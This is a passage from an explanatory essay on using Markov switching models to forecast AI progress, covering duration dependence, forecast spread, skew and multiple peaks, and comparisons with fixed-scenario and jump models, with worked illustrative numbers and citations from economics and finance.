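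Transition probabilities in a model of AI progress may need to change over time for at least three reasons. If companies hold enough spare chips to keep expanding for two quarters, a blockade is unlikely to cause a disruption immediately, but the chance of one jumps when the spare chips run out. An election or a new treaty could change the odds of a deliberate slowdown overnight. And if AI systems take over more of the research, they might end a stall sooner by testing more ideas, but also make progress more vulnerable to a loss of chips. Transition rates estimated from the years when people did nearly all the research would then be out of date.

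The chance of leaving a state can also depend on how long the state has lasted. A two-year pause agreed by treaty is very unlikely to end in its first seven quarters and quite likely to end in the eighth. A model in which the pause has a fixed 1/8 chance of ending each quarter gives the right average length, but a 61% probability that the pause ends before the eighth quarter.

Two studies of GNP growth found that recessions become more likely to end the longer they last, but their results differ for expansions. Durland and McCurdy, in *Duration Dependent Transitions in a Markov Model of U.S. GNP Growth* (1994), found no such effect for expansions. *A Markov Switching Model of GNP Growth With Duration Dependence* (1997), which includes prewar data, found that expansions are more likely to end when young.

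Suppose a disruption in the AI example has a 2% chance of ending after its first quarter, 4% after its second, 6% after its third and so on. It would then last an average of 8.5 quarters, about as long as in the original version. But the chance that it lasts more than four years falls from 12% to 5%, and the chance that it ends within two quarters falls from 23% to 6%. We couldn't tell the two versions apart from one finished disruption, but the reserve a government should hold would be quite different under each.

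### Do switching models forecast better?

In economics, switching models have a better record of describing the past than of predicting growth. Michael Clements and Hans-Martin Krolzig compared them with linear models of US GNP in 1998. The switching models captured features of the business cycle that the linear ones missed but did not forecast notably better. In a comparison published in 2013, Marcelle Chauvet and Simon Potter assessed forecasts separately for expansions and recessions. Simple autoregressive models, which predict growth from its own recent values, were hard to beat in expansions. A model that combined several indicators with switching did best in recessions, when most others did poorly.

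In the AI example, the best linear forecast of next quarter's growth has a typical error of 0.350, even though the data come from a switching model. A forecaster who knew every parameter and the current state for certain would have a typical error of 0.324. Switching can therefore reduce the error at this horizon by at most about 7%, and errors in the transition probabilities could easily cancel that gain. The gain is small because progress is normal in nine quarters out of ten, when both models predict roughly the same growth.

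Average forecast accuracy over all quarters is a harsh test for a switching model, which is meant to handle the tenth of quarters with disruptions. But the AI record is too short for any other test, so after a few years of forecasts without a disruption, a straight line would look at least as good as a switching model, whichever was right.

### False precision

Since the probabilities can't be estimated from the data and the borrowed rates differ, a critic can fairly say that a figure like 1.4% a quarter makes a guess look like a measurement. A plain trend with wide error bars might be a more honest way to show the uncertainty.

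But extending a trend line also assumes values for the transition probabilities, namely zero. Past disruptions would have lowered the fitted trend, but the AI record contains none, so extending the trend assumes that none will happen. Sixteen quarters without a disruption don't justify that assumption, and wider error bars don't correct it if they stay centred on the same line. The table shows how expected progress over five years, starting in the normal state, varies with the chance of a disruption. All other values come from the running example.

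| Chance that a disruption starts, per quarter | Expected progress over 20 quarters (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| 0 (a plain trend) | 20.0 |
| 0.7% | 19.4 |
| 1.4% | 18.9 |
| 2.9% | 17.8 |
| 5.6% | 16.2 |

The critic is right about any single row, because a forecaster who published only the 18.9 would hide a choice that can change the forecast by several quarters' worth of progress. Publishing the range shows the effect of that choice and lets a reader who thinks disruptions are rarer pick a different row. The same argument applies to fast spells, which a plain trend also leaves out and which would raise the forecast.

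## How the persistence of states changes the spread of forecasts

Two forecasters who expect disruptions to take up 10% of the time can still disagree about how wide a five-year forecast should be. If one expects disruptions to last about three months on average and the other expects 20 years, they will predict the same average progress, but the second forecast will have more than four times the spread of the first.

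The calculations below use the running example, so all the numbers are illustrative. They leave out ordinary noise at first, because it would add the same amount to every forecast.

### Adding up the quarters

In a single quarter, the state's average growth is 1.0 with probability 0.9 and 0.2 with probability 0.1, so its mean is 0.92 and its variance is 0.9 × 0.08² + 0.1 × 0.72² = 0.0576. In general, the variance is π₁π₂Δ², where π₁ and π₂ are the long-run shares of time in the two states and Δ is the difference between their average growth.

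If each quarter's state were independent of the others, the variances would add up, and the variance over 20 quarters would be 20 × 0.0576. But disrupted quarters tend to cluster, so we also have to add a covariance for every pair of quarters. The influence of today's state is multiplied by φ = p₁₁ + p₂₂ − 1 each quarter, so the covariance between two quarters k quarters apart is π₁π₂Δ²φᵏ.

A period of h quarters contains h − 1 pairs of neighbours, h − 2 pairs that are two quarters apart, and so on. The variance of a sum counts each pair twice, so

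variance = π₁π₂Δ² × [h + 2(h − 1)φ + 2(h − 2)φ² + … + 2φʰ⁻¹]

Adding up the series in the brackets gives

variance = π₁π₂Δ² × [h(1 + φ)/(1 − φ) − 2φ(1 − φʰ)/(1 − φ)²]

If disruptions last 8 quarters on average, φ is 0.861. Over 20 quarters, the first term in the brackets is 268 and the second is 84.8, so the difference is 183.2. Multiplying this by 0.0576 gives a variance of 10.55, or a standard deviation of 3.25 quarters of normal progress.

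The term in brackets equals h when φ is 0 and approaches h² as φ approaches 1. The standard deviation therefore grows with the square root of the horizon if states change all the time, and in proportion to the horizon if they hardly ever change. Making the horizon four times as long doubles the standard deviation in the first case and quadruples it in the second.

*Moments of Markov switching models* (Timmermann, 2000) derives the variance, skew and correlations for models with any number of states, including models in which the noise differs between states. Differences in noise have only a small effect here. Adding noise of 0.3 in both states raises the total standard deviation over 20 quarters from 3.25 to 3.51. Tripling the noise in disrupted quarters raises it only to 3.71, because noise is independent from quarter to quarter and much of it cancels out.

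### Longer disruptions with the same share of time

Progress is disrupted 10% of the time throughout the table, and only how long the states last varies. One column is for a forecaster who doesn't know the current state and relies on the long-run share of time spent in each state, and the other is for one who is certain that progress is normal today.

| Mean disruption (quarters) | Mean normal spell (quarters) | Standard deviation over 20 quarters, current state unknown | Standard deviation over 20 quarters, normal today |
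|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| 4 | 36 | 2.46 | 2.28 |
| 8 | 72 | 3.25 | 2.63 |
| 20 | 180 | 4.04 | 2.41 |
| 80 | 720 | 4.59 | 1.48 |
| States never change | – | 4.80 | 0 |

In the first row, φ is 0 (the exact mean length is 10/9), so today's state does not affect future states and the two forecasters agree. When the current state is unknown, expected progress is 18.4 units in every row, but the spread keeps rising as the states get longer.

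For the forecaster who knows that progress is normal, the spread peaks at about 2.64 when disruptions last around ten quarters, then falls as they get longer. Longer disruptions have to be rarer to keep their share of time at 10%. With disruptions of 8 quarters, the chance that at least one starts within the next 20 quarters is 24%, and the average loss in that period if one does is 4.6 units. With disruptions of 80 quarters, the average loss rises to 7.8 units, but the chance falls to under 3%. The loss can't keep growing to offset the falling chance because the forecast covers only 20 quarters.

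When states last a very long time, uncertainty about the current state therefore adds more to a forecast's variance than anything that happens later. Not knowing whether progress is disrupted today accounts for 82% of the first forecaster's variance when disruptions last 80 quarters, but only 19% when they last 8 quarters.

*Multimodality of the Markov binomial distribution* (Dekking and Kong, 2011) gives a longer variance formula that works for any starting probabilities, so it covers both forecasters and everyone in between. Hamilton's filter usually leaves a forecaster in between, and each new growth figure can change the spread of the forecast as well as its average. The table applies the formula to the forecaster from the earlier example, who saw two readings of 0.3 and then one of 1.0.

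| Probability that progress is disrupted today | Expected progress over 20 quarters | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.9 | 2.63 |
| 12% (after the reading of 1.0) | 18.3 | 3.35 |
| 94% (after two readings of 0.3) | 14.4 | 4.84 |
| 100% | 14.2 | 4.82 |

A forecast made during a disruption is much more uncertain than one made in normal times, because the disruption could end next quarter or last beyond the forecast period. A straight-line trend with constant noise has error bars of the same width in both cases.

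The starting state affects total growth even over long horizons. Growth in the distant future doesn't depend on today's state, but the total also includes near-term growth, which does. Guidolin and Timmermann (2004), in *Term Structure of Risk under Alternative Econometric Specifications*, fitted a four-state switching model to monthly US stock and bond returns from 1954 to 1999 and calculated how much an investor could lose over periods of up to two years. They found that the current state mattered significantly even for the longest period.

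In the AI example, a forecaster who starts from a disruption instead of a normal quarter expects 4.7 fewer units of progress over 20 quarters and about 5.0 fewer over much longer periods. The difference in spread, however, becomes less important as the period gets longer. Over 80 quarters, the standard deviation is 7.52 for a forecaster who doesn't know the current state and 7.22 for one who knows that progress is normal.

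### Longer disruptions that start just as often

Holding the share of time spent in disruption fixed gives a clean comparison, but not always the right one. Apart from recessions, the histories a forecaster might borrow from have slow spells that start at similar rates and differ mainly in length. A forecaster who trusts the starting rate more than the length should instead hold the rate fixed at 1/72 a quarter. Longer disruptions then take up more of the time and also lower the average.

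| Mean disruption (quarters) | Long-run share of time disrupted | Expected progress over 20 quarters, normal today | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.5% | 19.8 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 10% | 18.9 | 2.63 |
| 80 | 53% | 18.0 | 4.17 |
| Never ends | 100% | 17.9 | 4.40 |

The spread no longer falls for very long disruptions. The earlier fall was due entirely to long disruptions becoming rarer, which doesn't happen here. In the last row, the disruption is a lasting break that has a 1/72 chance of happening each quarter.

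Making 80-quarter disruptions permanent hardly changes a five-year forecast that starts from normal progress. Such a forecast depends on whether disruptions tend to last one year or five, but very little on whether they last 20 years or 100. The long-run average is far more sensitive to how long disruptions last. For a forecaster who doesn't know the current state, lengthening disruptions from 8 quarters to 80 lowers expected five-year progress from 18.4 to 11.6 units and raises the standard deviation from 3.25 to 7.34.

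### Skew and double peaks

The standard deviation of a switching model's forecast can be misleading. Suppose progress is normal today and disruptions last 8 quarters on average. There is a 76% chance that no disruption occurs in the next 20 quarters and progress reaches the full 20 units. In the other 24% of cases, progress averages 15.4 units. The mean is 18.9 and the standard deviation is 2.63, so the usual band of one standard deviation either side of the mean runs from about 16.2 to 21.5, even though progress cannot exceed 20 units without noise or a fast state.

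The long tail is on the low side. *A note on the state occupancy distribution for Markov chains* (Pollett, 2025) gives an exact formula for the number of periods that a two-state chain spends in either state, given where it started. The chance of k disrupted quarters out of n is the chance that the first is disrupted times the chance of k − 1 in the remaining n − 1, plus the chance that the first is normal times the chance of k in the remaining n − 1. In the AI example, this gives about a 5% chance that at least half of the 20 quarters are disrupted, which would leave progress at 12 units or fewer. Under a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation, the chance would be about 0.5%. A government that used the bell curve to plan its reserves would underestimate this risk by a factor of about ten.

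The skew comes from the difference in average growth between states. Timmermann shows that if the noise follows a bell curve, a model whose states differ only in the size of their noise has no skew, though extreme outcomes become more common in both directions. If disruptions made AI progress more erratic without slowing it down, the forecast would have fatter tails but stay symmetrical. Adding periods of fast progress to the model would lengthen the upper tail, and if they were common enough, the skew could reverse.

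Persistent states can also give the forecast more than one peak. Dekking and Kong started from a puzzling result in chemistry simulations, where the concentration of a dissolved substance showed two peaks instead of one. The substance flows with water but sometimes sticks to the surrounding material. A particle that is either moving or stuck follows a two-state Markov chain, so the distance it travels depends on how long it spends moving, just as AI progress in the example depends on how long it stays normal.

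They proved that the distribution of time spent in one state can have one, two or three peaks, and that any extra peaks must be at the two ends. For AI progress, those ends are no disruption and disruption throughout. If φ is zero or negative, there is only one peak. One of their examples covers 200 periods, with states that last 100 and about 33 periods on average. Its distribution has three peaks, one at each end and a broad one in the middle for mixtures of the two states.

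The table shows how the peaks develop in the AI example over 20 quarters, when the forecaster doesn't know the current state.

| Mean disruption (quarters) | Chance of no disruption (20 units) | Chance of disruption throughout (4 units) | Chance of something in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 69% | 0.8% | 30% |
| 80 | 88% | 7.9% | 4.5% |
| States never change | 90% | 10% | 0% |

In the first row, the second peak is so small that ordinary noise would probably smooth it away. In the second row, the peaks are 16 units apart, and noise with a standard deviation of 1.34 over the 20 quarters could not merge them. The mean of 18.4 is a poor guide in this case, because progress will most likely be close to 20 but might be close to 4. A forecaster should report the two cases separately.

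The extra peaks disappear when the forecast period is long compared with how long the states last. In 1924 Markov showed that, under certain conditions, the distribution of time spent in a state approaches a bell curve as the period grows. Over five years, a bell curve is reasonable if disruptions last about three months, but not if they last two years.

### When the states never change

In the last row of the table, the model is a blend of two fixed scenarios. Progress is either permanently normal or permanently disrupted, and the only uncertainty is which scenario holds. Many AI forecasts take this form. For example, Whitfill and colleagues compare a scenario in which OpenAI's compute keeps growing on trend with one in which it follows the company's spending projections to 2030 and then grows at its 2029–2030 rate. They give a forecast for each scenario and include no chance of switching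 between them.

In their forecasts, the slowdown delays harder milestones by more, because a larger share of the time it takes to reach them passes at the slower pace. With fixed scenarios, the gap between the slow and normal scenarios keeps widening throughout the forecast. Switching limits this gap, because slow spells eventually end and disruptions eventually interrupt normal ones. The table compares a fixed-scenario forecast that gives the slow scenario a 10% probability with a switching forecast that starts with a 10% chance of being in a disruption.

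| Horizon | Standard deviation, fixed scenarios | Standard deviation, switching (8-quarter disruptions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| 5 years | 4.8 | 3.25 |
| 25 years | 24 | 8.5 |

Fixed scenarios are a good approximation when the horizon is much shorter than a typical disruption. Over one year, their standard deviation is almost the same as the switching model's, but over 25 years it is nearly three times as large. At that range, fixed scenarios are suitable only for causes that would be permanent, such as a physical limit on chips.

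### The same losses as jumps

A jump model can have the same average loss as the switching model and still give a wider forecast. In the matching jump model from earlier, jumps arrive once every 80 quarters and remove 6.4 units on average. Each jump is 0.8 times a random number of quarters with a mean of 8, so jump sizes vary as much as the losses from disruptions. Expected progress over 20 quarters is again 18.4.

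For jumps, the variance per quarter is the arrival rate times the average squared size, or 0.0125 × 76.8 = 0.96. Because jumps are independent, the quarterly variances add up to 19.2 over 20 quarters, which gives a standard deviation of 4.38.

| Horizon (quarters) | Standard deviation, jumps | Standard deviation, switching, current state unknown | Standard deviation, switching, normal today |
|---|---|---|---|
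| 4 | 1.96 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 4.38 | 3.25 | 2.63 |
| 80 | 8.76 | 7.52 | 7.22 |

The gap is largest at short horizons because a jump applies its whole loss at once. A disruption that starts two quarters before the end of the forecast has removed at most 1.6 units by then, however long it eventually lasts, while the matching jump would already have removed 6.4 units on average. About 7% of jumps would remove more than 16 units, the most a disruption could remove over the full 20 quarters. Since capability can't normally fall, some of the extra spread in the jump model comes from outcomes that couldn't happen.

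Some of the gap remains at any horizon. In the long run, the variance of the switching model grows by 0.77 a quarter, compared with 0.96 for the jump model. This is because a new disruption can't start while another is under way, so a long disruption leaves less time for others, whereas a large jump doesn't make the next one any less likely.

Variation in the size of the jumps also adds a lot to the spread. If every jump removed exactly 6.4 units, the standard deviation over 20 quarters would be 3.20, slightly below the switching model's 3.25. A forecaster who chose between the two models by their spreads would mostly be comparing assumptions about the size of the largest shocks.

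The models differ more clearly in how a shock changes the forecast. A forecaster using the jump model lowers the level once and then forecasts the same further progress as before, 18.4 units with a standard deviation of 4.38. In the switching model, news that a disruption has begun lowers expected progress over the next 20 quarters from 18.9 units to 14.2 and raises the standard deviation from 2.63 to 4.82. An AI company deciding whether to sign a five-year contract for chips would have good reason to wait for more information under the switching model but not under the jump model.

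### Uncertainty about persistence itself

So far, the forecaster has known how long disruptions last on average, but not knowing this doesn't necessarily widen the forecast. Suppose disruptions take up 10% of the time, progress is normal today, and the forecaster gives equal odds to mean lengths of 1.1, 8 and 80 quarters. The combined standard deviation is 1.94, lower than the 2.63 for a forecaster who is sure that the length is 8. Eight quarters is close to the length that makes a five-year forecast widest, so a forecaster who is unsure of it gives weight to lengths that produce narrower forecasts.

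If the starting rate is fixed instead, the spread depends strongly on the mean length of disruptions. A forecaster who has seen a single disruption of 8 quarters can only place that mean between about 2 and 36 quarters. With a starting rate of 1/72 and normal progress today, the standard deviation over 20 quarters is 0.93 at the lower end of that range and 3.90 at the upper end.

To see how this affects a combined forecast, we can give the two ends equal odds. That exaggerates the uncertainty, since values in the middle are more likely, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.

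| Horizon | Standard deviation, mean length known to be 8 | Standard deviation, mean length 2 or 36 with equal odds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.63 | 2.92 |
| 25 years | 8.2 | 17.1 |

Uncertainty about the mean length of disruptions barely affects the spread of forecasts over 5 years but doubles it over 25 years, partly because long disruptions then have time to finish. The two mean lengths also imply different average paces of progress, and this difference adds up every quarter, accounting for 6% of the combined variance at 5 years and 29% at 25 years.

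Financial economists have found the same effect in share prices. In *Are Stocks Really Less Volatile in the Long Run?*, Lubos Pastor and Robert Stambaugh found that shares are riskier for investors over long periods, even with two centuries of data. Investors don't know the true average return, and this uncertainty compounds over time, as Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, explains in an article on their work. It more than offset the tendency of better years to follow bad ones, which is why shares are usually considered less risky over long periods. The finding depends on prior assumptions, and it reverses if one assumes that shares never have a lower expected return than cash.

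A recovery state would steady AI progress in a similar way. With the four-quarter recovery at a pace of 1.4 from the three-state example, the variance grows by 0.60 a quarter in the long run instead of 0.77, because faster growth after a disruption makes up for part of the loss. But forecasters know no more about the pace and length of a recovery than about the disruption before it, so adding the state narrows the forecast only if they treat their guesses about the recovery as certain.

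Persistence might also change in the future, for example if AI systems take over most of the research. *On the Long Run Volatility of Stocks* describes work by Davide Pettenuzzo and Allan Timmermann, who allowed for future breaks in the process that generates share returns and found that this raised the long-run variance significantly.

The longest-lasting states widen the spread of long-range forecasts the most and are also the hardest to estimate. Timmermann points out that if the chance of returning to an earlier state is close to zero, switching is very difficult to tell from a lasting break in any finite sample.

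Guidolin and Timmermann's results show that the errors can be large in practice. They used several standard models to estimate the loss that an investor should exceed only 1% of the time. For a portfolio split equally between shares and bonds, the estimates were similar one month ahead, from 5% to 7% of the portfolio's value, but ranged from 8% to 28% two years ahead.

They then tested the models on returns from 1980 to 1999, re-estimating them as new data came in. The switching model was the best overall at predicting the 1% threshold, which is some evidence that it captures rare disasters well. It did worse at the 5% threshold, where a simple method that resampled past returns did better. For bonds one year ahead, returns fell below the switching model's 5% threshold 23% of the time instead of 5%.

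Guidolin and Timmermann had at least 26 years of monthly data for each of these forecasts, but they treated the estimated parameters as exact. To account for uncertainty in these parameters, they suggest drawing a set at random from the range that the data allow, simulating the future with it, and repeating this many times. Forecasters could use the same method for AI, but the draws would have to come mostly from the forecaster's prior.
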